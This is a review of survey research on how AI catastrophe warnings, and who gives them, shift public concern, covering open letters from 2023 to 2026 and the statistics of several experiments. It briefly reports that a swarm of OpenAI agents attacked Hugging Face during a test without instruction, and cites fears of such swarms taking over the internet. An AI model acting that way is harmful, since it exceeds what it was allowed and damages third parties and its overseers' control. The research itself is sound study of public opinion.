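# Survey experiments on AI risk warnings and the people who give them

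## AI catastrophe warnings and how survey experiments test them

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The warnings mostly concern AI systems that escape human control and people who use AI to do great harm, for example with biological weapons. Survey experiments can test how these warnings affect readers. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. Only a small number of studies have applied this method to AI warnings. Most vary what the warning says, and few vary the messenger, meaning the person or organization that gives it.

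### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

The first widely publicised warning of this period was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. A week later, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, and by 5 May the institute had collected 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI was one of the few heads of an AI developer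 to sign. In a single paragraph, the letter raised concerns as different as propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is a pure example of an extinction warning, a message that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity (some studies call this an existential risk message). It contained no policy proposal. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Turing laureates Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives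 of three leading developers, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Meta's leaders did not sign.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had a broader coalition and a stronger demand than its earlier effort. Signers called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers at the launch. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the musician will.i.am and the Vatican's AI expert Paolo Benanti.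 The accompanying list of concerns put extinction last, after economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and national security.

In 2026 AI developers became the most prominent messengers. Amodei began the year with the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026) called it more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures within days. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They feared that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according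 to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a cause that had moved from sceptics and academics to company co-founders and chief scientists, and reported Altman's remark that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The employees made the modest request that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported the request that way, describing tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. But Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the staff had urged the government to slow development. Researchers who want to test the letter on the public therefore have to choose whether to present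 its actual request or the version most people heard.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the staff letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without any instruction to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that the 2023 proposals to pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. He still opposed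 a full stop in November, when he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### Two disputes that became research questions

Critics have doubted the people who give these warnings from the start. On the day the extinction statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf still objected to him because his company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and because Karpf did not think the industry should regulate itself.

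A developer warning, meaning one from a company that builds AI or from its leaders or staff, could plausibly work better or worse than the same words from a professor. Readers may find it more credible because it seems to go against the speaker's interest, since few manufacturers announce that their product might be catastrophic. Or they may take it as a boast about the product's power, or as a bid for rules that would burden smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. Argument alone can't settle which reading the public adopts, so the first research question is whether the messenger matters.

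The second question is whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, the damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Some critics say they do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) called this claim the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had argued in the press release that governments and industry had to deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

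### What a study can vary, and what it can measure

The history above is not enough to answer either question, because the warnings differ in many ways at once. If concern about AI had risen more after the 2026 staff letter than after the 2023 pause letter, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. The letters had different signers, made different requests, warned of different harms and appeared at different stages of the technology.

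An experimenter can separately vary who gives a warning, what it says and which harm it names. The same paragraph can appear under the name of a university scientist, a company head or a journalist. The text can include or omit, for example, a probability, a vivid story or a request for a six-month pause. The harm can be anything from extinction to a cyberattack to lost jobs. The harm is part of what the text says, but it deserves separate treatment because the distraction hypothesis depends on it. A clean test changes one of the three and holds the other two fixed.

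Ordinary opinion polls do not measure a messenger's effect, even when they mention one. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support a six-month pause, and told all of them that more than 1,000 "technology leaders" had signed a letter in favour of one. Because everyone read the same sentence, the poll cannot show whether mentioning the leaders changed the answers. To test that, YouGov would have had to leave them out of the question for a random half of the sample. (The label was also loose, since Bengio and Russell are professors.) The poll that accompanied the superintelligence statement has the same limit. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported that 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but this figure does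 not show whether Hinton's or Prince Harry's signature made anyone more likely to hold that view.

Studies also differ in what they measure after the text, and the outcomes are less interchangeable than they look:

- Perceived likelihood is a belief about the world, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within ten years.
- Concern is how much the prospect worries the respondent. Someone may put the chance of extinction at 1% and worry about it a great deal.
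- Support for regulation also depends on what the respondent thinks of governments, so it can stay flat while concern rises.
- Willingness to act covers things like signing a petition. Stated willingness costs nothing, and a researcher who offers a real petition to sign gets a somewhat harder test.

In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. Across the three experiments they measured 19 outcomes, including support for a petition on responsible AI and signing one.

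### How the method works: an invented example

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign 1,000 of them to read a short extinction warning. The other 1,000, the control group, read either nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. Everyone then rates their concern about AI on a 10-point scale. The control group averages 5.0 and the warning group averages 5.3.

Random assignment allows the researchers to attribute the difference to the warning. Before anyone reads anything, the two groups have about the same mix of ages, political views and prior worries about AI, as well as traits that nobody thought to measure. A before-and-after study, by contrast, questions the same people before and after a message and has no comparison group. If such a study had run through late July 2026, a rise from 5.0 to 5.3 could have come from the message or from the news about Hugging Face. In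 a randomized experiment, that news reaches both groups alike, so its effect cancels out.

The choice of control group affects how to interpret a difference between groups. Hoes and Gilardi showed their control group no headlines, so the difference between that group and the one that read about extinction combines the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading about AI at all. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and comparing the extinction group with them helps separate the two effects.

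The effect size here is 0.3 points. Another study may use a 5-point scale, so to compare results, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the SD is 2.5, the effect is 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12 SD, which is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the warning will be more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. On a yes-or-no question that splits the control group evenly, a shift of 0.12 SD amounts to about 5 percentage points.

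Two random groups will differ somewhat by chance even if the text has no effect. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference between their averages, which here is 2.5 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.11 points. The observed gap of 0.3 points is 2.7 times as large. If the text had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur in roughly 7 of every 1,000 repetitions of the experiment. Researchers write this as p = 0.007 and by convention call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.08 to 0.52 points.

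Statistical significance depends on sample size as well as the size of the gap, so a significant result is not necessarily an important one. With 200 people per group, the same gap of 0.3 would give a p of about 0.23, and the researchers could not rule out chance. With 10,000 per group, even a gap of 0.07 points would be significant, though too small to matter to a campaigner.

Studies that compare messengers need especially large samples. If a scientist's warning raises concern by 0.12 SD and a company head's identical warning raises it by 0.06 SD, the scientist is twice as effective, but the difference between them is only 0.06 SD, or 0.15 points. With 1,000 readers per messenger, that difference gives a p-value of about 0.18. Researchers would need about 4,400 people per messenger for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 1,100 per group for the original comparison with no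 warning. A study that finds no difference between messengers may therefore have been too small to detect one.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by testing many things and reporting what worked. If a warning has no effect on anything, a team that checks 20 outcomes should still expect one of them to reach p < 0.05 by luck. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, lets readers count the tests the team planned. A preregistered plan can still include many tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across their three experiments and adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. In the third experiment, this adjustment raised the p-value for a 0.31-point increase in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm from 0.04 to 0.25.

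Some weaknesses remain even with preregistration and random assignment. Respondents may guess what the researchers want to hear (a demand effect) or may have come across similar warnings before the study (pretreatment). Many also come from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for pay.

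## Before-and-after studies of warnings in the media and at events

Most of the earliest tests of AI warnings were before-and-after studies. The Existential Risk Observatory ran them in December 2022 and April 2023, AI Impacts published similar polls in 2024, and the hosts of a Harvard book talk surveyed their audience in March 2026. Noah Wilson, in a pilot from about 2025, skipped the first round of questions and asked readers directly whether a text had changed their views. All of these studies are small. People who campaign on AI risk ran or co-ran all of them except AI Impacts' polls.

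### Articles and videos, 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which calls itself an advocate for reducing threats to human survival, considers it imperative to educate the public about AI. Alexia Georgiadis wrote the paper on its first study, and Otto Barten presented the results in *Paper Summary* (2023). The Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people, with one media item per survey. Three items were videos: a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings, a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears. The other seven were articles from outlets such as CNBC, Vox, the Washington Post and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

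The Observatory measured the effect with two indicators. For "Human Extinction Events", participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, from most to least probable, before and after the item. The Observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to the second list or moved it up. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants met that test, with an average of 40%. For "Human Extinction Percentage", participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

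These numbers measure different things. The list shows whether AI comes to mind, and in the discussion under the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, Barten wrote that more than 90% of people named neither AI nor robots when first asked. They typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. Almost everyone could therefore only move up or stay the same on this indicator. People who have just watched a warning about AI may also add it to their list only because it is fresh in their minds. On the other hand, about 60% of participants neither added AI nor moved it up, even though adding it was the obvious way to please the researchers.

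The Observatory coded the percentage question in one direction too, counting any rise as an effect and grouping falls with no change. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Otto Barten's summary, objected that this hides the people an item made less worried and treats a tiny rise like a large one. Barten replied that the full paper also covered average changes. The 6.8-point figure is one of those averages, so it avoids both problems. The Observatory did not measure how long the change lasted, but it cited earlier research to suggest that about half of such effects persist.

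In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys of 50 people each, this time only with Americans. It added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. All seven items raised both concern and the stated chance of extinction:

| Item | Rise in stated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
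| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys, and Fox News came last on concern. But the Fox News video raised participants' estimates of the chance of extinction about as much as The Economist did, and one of the two weakest items on that measure was a Time article co-written by Barten, who summarised the Observatory's earlier study. The text also differed between outlets, so a weak result could reflect the writing as easily as the outlet.

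The Observatory's finding about video has the same weakness. In the December 2022 study, videos raised awareness by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, but the study included only three videos, with different speakers and scripts. The April 2023 study included one video and one article from Fox News. The video raised the stated chance of extinction more, while the article raised concern slightly more. Across both studies, longer articles tended to have more effect, and longer videos slightly more, so length may explain some of the differences between items.

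An exchange among readers of the 2023 summary shows how easily people can infer a messenger effect from such results. The CNN segment on Hawking did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius might be the reason. Jakub Kraus pointed out that most of the segment, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author. CNBC's article, which was mostly about Hawking, had an unremarkable effect.

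### Counterarguments and answer formats

Katja Grace and Nathan Young compiled a list of reasons to think that AI could end or disempower humanity for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term consequences of AI. They wanted to know whether the arguments they found weak would also fail to persuade the public. Grace described the result in September 2024, in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. She called it a "small and scrappy poll" and said it had not been carefully analyzed or checked for errors.

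The four polls reached about 570 people, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts recruited only people in America, through the online platform Positly. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. A typical text, from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, has four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, they won't manage to make those goals compatible with human welfare, the systems will be competent enough to gain power, and so AI will control the future at humanity's expense.

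The first poll showed counterarguments under each argument, such as that AI may not tend to have bad goals. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, even though many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

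The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 repetitions, and one as uneven as the main poll's, roughly 100 people to 75, about once in 15. However, AI Impacts compared one poll with later ones rather than randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, so differences between the samples could have contributed to the reversal.

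The answer format also affected the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their answers more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons started from substantially lower estimates, which Young attributed to the "under 1%" and "1–5%" buttons making low answers seem more acceptable. The overall starting estimates, an average of 24% and a median of 11%, therefore depend partly on the mix of formats. Sliders produce accidental rises as well as falls, so a study that counts only the people who moved up, as the Observatory did, will include some who did not change their minds.

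Texts about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most, followed by texts about dangerous new agents. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised Grace because campaigners rely on it so often. Readers of the post offered a plausible explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and many participants had started higher, so someone who started at 24% had a reason to lower their estimate. The same appeal might therefore raise estimates in an audience that starts near zero.

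### A book talk at Harvard, 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The audience's estimates of the risk went up even though they also heard counterarguments. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, the moderator, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, put objections and questions to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares could answer each objection, whereas AI Impacts' participants saw counterarguments with no reply. A reader of AI Impacts' post had suggested adding replies, but nobody has yet compared the two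 formats directly.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges between "under 5%" and "above 95%". The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the typical change, because the ranges in that part of the scale are 20 points wide and the median can only move by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine respondents raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 61% gave the same answer both times.

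Average confidence in the estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. Agreement had little room to rise, going from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The size of the shift in perceived risk depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

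| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.) Confidence followed the same pattern, rising most, by 0.8 points, among people who had heard only a little. The groups had similar estimates before the talk, so different starting points do not explain the pattern. Pretreatment would produce this result, because someone who already knows the arguments has less to learn from hearing them again. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may also have been better able to appreciate the objections, but only two of those ten people changed their answer. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity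 only after the talk, so a person who found it eye-opening may have decided in hindsight that they had known little.

The audience was also far from typical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate on a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, was 5%. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the extinction statement. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument or unusually set in their opinion of it.

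### Asking people whether they changed

Wilson reported much larger effects in *Effective AI Outreach*. His stated aim is to help build a mass movement that would force governments to slow AI development. His pilot, which is undated but cites events of January 2025, had 100 participants in the United States, 80 from Prolific and 20 friends and family members. He randomly assigned the Prolific participants to one of four texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the reading. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

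Wilson asked participants about their views only after the reading. The questions were "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", with loss of control and human extinction as examples, and "Has this reading impacted your views on federal regulation of the AI industry?" The options for each were less, no change, slightly more, moderately more and much more. Three of the five options were increases, so a person answering at random would report an increase 60% of the time.

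Balanced options would not have fixed the main problem, which is that many respondents, when asked how much their opinion changed, report their current opinion instead. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, call this response substitution. A reader who has worried about AI for years can only say so on Wilson's form by ticking "much more concerned".

Graham and Coppock tested the explanation by randomly choosing some people to state their current opinion before they reported any change. This lowered the share reporting a change by 10 percentage points. The effect could be much larger on a partisan subject. Among Republicans who read a list of provisions in the 2017 US tax law, 70% said that it made them more supportive, compared with 30% of those who had first stated their opinion, according to the corrected tables in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*. These groups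 were small, with 37 and 47 people. A randomized experiment with the same list found little effect on Republicans or Democrats. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, the answers to "did this change your mind?" pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment.

SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a similar gap on a question about concern. When asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned after a new COVID variant emerged. Another group stated how concerned they were and then imagined how concerned they would have been without the news. By that measure, only 17% had become more concerned. This ratio can't be used to correct Wilson's 79%, because the subject and the options were different, but his figure probably overstates how many people changed.

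Wilson also claims a moderate effect on concern, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. This statistic measures how far the average results of the four texts differ from one another. It would be zero if all four texts had alarmed people equally, even if they had alarmed them a lot, so it cannot show that reading them had an effect. The differences between the texts could also be due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation), although the story about losing control had the highest averages on both questions.

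The choice of question may also explain why Wilson's results contradict those of AI Impacts. Eighty per cent of people who read Wilson's summary of expert concern said it made them more concerned, while the appeal to expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' polls. Wilson also mentioned in his text that most of the AI researchers in one survey put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more. If that figure lowered some readers' estimates, his questions could not have detected it.

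### The missing comparison group

Asking the same question before and after a warning is clearly better than asking people how their views changed, as the statistician Lumley (2022) has argued about opinion polls in general. If the same people answer both times, the study also needs fewer participants, because answers vary far more between people than they do for one person over a few minutes.

In the earlier invented example of a 10-point scale with an SD of 2.5, if answers before and after the warning have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average change among 100 people is 2.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8) / 100), or about 0.16 points. If the researchers divided those 100 people equally into a warning group and a control group and asked everyone once, the standard error of the difference between groups would be 2.5 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.5 points. They would need about 1,000 people to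 match the precision of the before-and-after study. That precision is why the Observatory could detect a rise in concern with only 50 people per item. It could not rank the items reliably, because a gap of 0.2 points between two of them could easily arise by chance.

But a precise estimate does not show what caused the change. News is unlikely to explain a change within one sitting, though it matters a great deal over longer periods. Before seeing any item, 6.9% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI as an extinction risk in December 2022, and 12.3% did in April 2023. The Observatory called this growth of 178%, but the increase is about 78%. The earlier sample was also partly Dutch. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's later survey of 300 people, reported a share of 24%.

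When people are surveyed before and after a warning in a single sitting, they may raise their risk estimate because they have spent ten minutes thinking about AI, or because they can tell what the researchers hope to see, instead of being persuaded by the warning. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt social pressure after a talk, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. People whose risk estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real persuasion. But people who were going along with the speaker might well have raised both answers too.

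Researchers can deal with these explanations and keep the advantages of asking twice if they question everyone before and after but give a random half a text on something else. If estimates in that half rose by 2 points, only 4.8 of the Observatory's 6.8 points would be due to the warning.

AI Impacts came closest to doing this. It introduced all eleven of its texts as arguments that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but one was a control that argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants who read the control got the same hint about what the researchers expected, but no reason to fear AI. Eight of the ten real arguments did better than the music text at raising estimates, and two did worse. Participants also rated the music text the third most compelling, though they may have meant that it was a good argument about music, as one reader suggested. Grace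 concluded that it looked much like the other arguments.

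## Randomized experiments on what a warning says

Academics have also run randomized experiments that vary the text of a warning while keeping the messenger the same or unnamed. So far, articles about everyday harms have changed readers' views much more than a single sentence about human extinction. Both kinds of text seem to change people's opinions of AI more easily than their views on what governments should do about it.

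### Emphasis framing

Most of these researchers start from the theory of framing, which says that the way a message presents an issue affects how people judge it. An emphasis framing effect occurs when a message leads people to give more weight to something they already knew. One common way to write this down treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad the person finds one aspect of AI, and each w is the weight they give that aspect, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose someone rates AI's medical benefits at +3 and the risk of losing control of it at −4, and gives the benefits 80% of the weight. Their attitude is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = +1.6. If a warning shifts the weights to 60% and 40%, their attitude falls to +0.2, although they have learned nothing. New information can instead change the ratings. If it convinces the person that losing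 control would be worse than they had thought, they might lower that rating from −4 to −6, which would reduce their attitude to +1.2 with the original weights.

If a warning works by shifting the weight readers give to different aspects of AI, its effect should fade once other aspects come back to mind, and an opposing message should cancel it. Researchers who survey people minutes after reading can't easily distinguish this shift from a change in beliefs.

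### A sentence and a picture

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran one of the earliest experiments, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,936 US adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organization NORC recruits by random sampling. Everyone read a definition of AI, and one randomly assigned group read nothing else. A second group also read that some people say AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third read that some people say it can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems", and a fourth read both sentences. The wording imitated two ways of presenting AI that Obozintsev (2018, *From Skynet to Siri*) and other researchers had found were common in the media.

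Respondents then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it with public money, and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores on the ban question and averaged the three answers into an index of support from 0 to 4. The index averaged 2.50 in the group that read no sentence, 2.59 after the positive sentence, 2.41 after the warning and 2.55 after both. Later researchers have summarised the result as 58% support with no sentence, 59% after the positive one and 55% after the warning, but the original article reports only the averages.

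The only statistically significant difference was between the positive sentence and the warning, at 0.17 SD. Compared with no sentence, the warning lowered support by 0.09 points, or about 0.10 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.21 to +0.03 points. That range includes both zero and a drop of 0.2 SD. With fewer than 500 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that the warning had no effect. The result for the group that read both sentences is just as hard to interpret, because the two messages may have cancelled out, as the theory predicts, or neither may have had much effect.

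Bingaman and colleagues also randomly varied the pictures next to the text. Some people saw an Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, others saw two friendly-looking robots, and others saw film villains: a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films) and Ultron from the Avengers films. The rest saw no picture. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but did in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the positive sentence beside the Echo Dot and Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning beside the villains.

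That gap of about half a point is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups with about 120 people each, and chance alone would put about 0.3 points between those extremes. But the extremes fell where text and picture matched, which counts in favour of a real effect because earlier research on other subjects had found that matching pairs reinforce each other.

### A full news article

In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University tested much longer texts on an opt-in panel matched to the US census. The journal Science Communication published the results in 2025. The sample had 3,165 respondents, and the three groups in the analysis had 1,330, 829 and 877 people. All three groups read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read only that, while the other two also read a mock news article. One group's article had 426 words on AI's benefits, and the other's had 405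 words on its risks.

| Outcome, on a 7-point scale | Benefits article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |
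| Trust that science solves problems | no clear effect | −0.22 |

(The published text gives identical figures for the second and third outcomes, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Judging from the p-values and group sizes, answers on development and regulation had an SD of about 1.8 points. On that basis, the risk article lowered support for development by about 0.38 SD, nearly four times the effect of Bingaman and colleagues' sentence, but raised support for regulation by only about 0.12 SD. The item on scientists comes closest to measuring support for a pause, because few technologies would have all their problems understood in advance.

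The risk article covered the same topics as the benefits article but gave each a negative turn. Where the benefits article promised personalised learning, the risk article suggested that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. The researchers list its harms as serious errors, surveillance and damage by "unfeeling robots", not extinction or permanent loss of control. The experiment is therefore good evidence about warnings of everyday harms but weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe. Because the article combined several harms, the researchers could not tell which one had the effect.

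The comparison with the control group is also flawed. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so hurried people stayed in that group. If hurried people have different views on AI, removing them produced some of the measured effect. Comparing the two article groups avoids most of this problem, since the same rule applied to both. Support for development differed by 0.91 points between them, or about half an SD, compared with 0.17 SD between Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences.

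### Near and distant dates

Some warnings give a timeframe, such as Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm within 6 to 12 months, while others, such as the one-sentence extinction statement, do not. *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* (Choi, 2023) tested the effect of timing. Readers saw news coverage of both the good and bad sides of AI, and Choi varied whether its effects would arrive in the near or the distant future. Near timing made AI seem riskier but not more beneficial. The experiment was based on construal level theory, which offers an explanation. According to the theory, people think about distant events in general terms, which makes the attractions more prominent, and about near events in practical terms, which makes the drawbacks more prominent.

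*Disentangling the effects of temporal framing on risk perception* (2022) pooled experiments on other subjects, many of them on health, and found that near timing raised perceived risk modestly, with a correlation of 0.10 (about 0.2 SD). That estimate rests on 14 results with only 977 participants in total. Near timing had a smaller effect on people's stated intentions and none on their attitudes or behaviour. Specific dates had a larger effect than vague ones. If the same holds for AI, giving a date would make a warning more alarming without making readers much more likely to act on it.

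### Tests of catastrophe texts

A more recent experiment did use texts about catastrophe, but only to check that its method worked. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and questioned them before and after they read a packet of articles. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as how models "think", rather than in mechanical ones changes readers' views of it. A separate "Doomsday" packet contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major societal harms, including the claim that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

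The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet changed their views substantially. The questions included whether humans might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Another 718 people answered the same sets of questions but read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Because these readers also spent time thinking about AI, the study comes close to the design that the before-and-after studies lacked. However, Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation or a pause, and the packet mixed catastrophe with other harms.

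Hou and colleagues' main result was that describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two rival hypotheses, so the result is evidence that any immediate effect is small, rather than just a failure to find one. Writers of warnings often worry about whether to say that an AI "wants" something. That choice probably matters less, at least in a single reading, than what the text says will happen.

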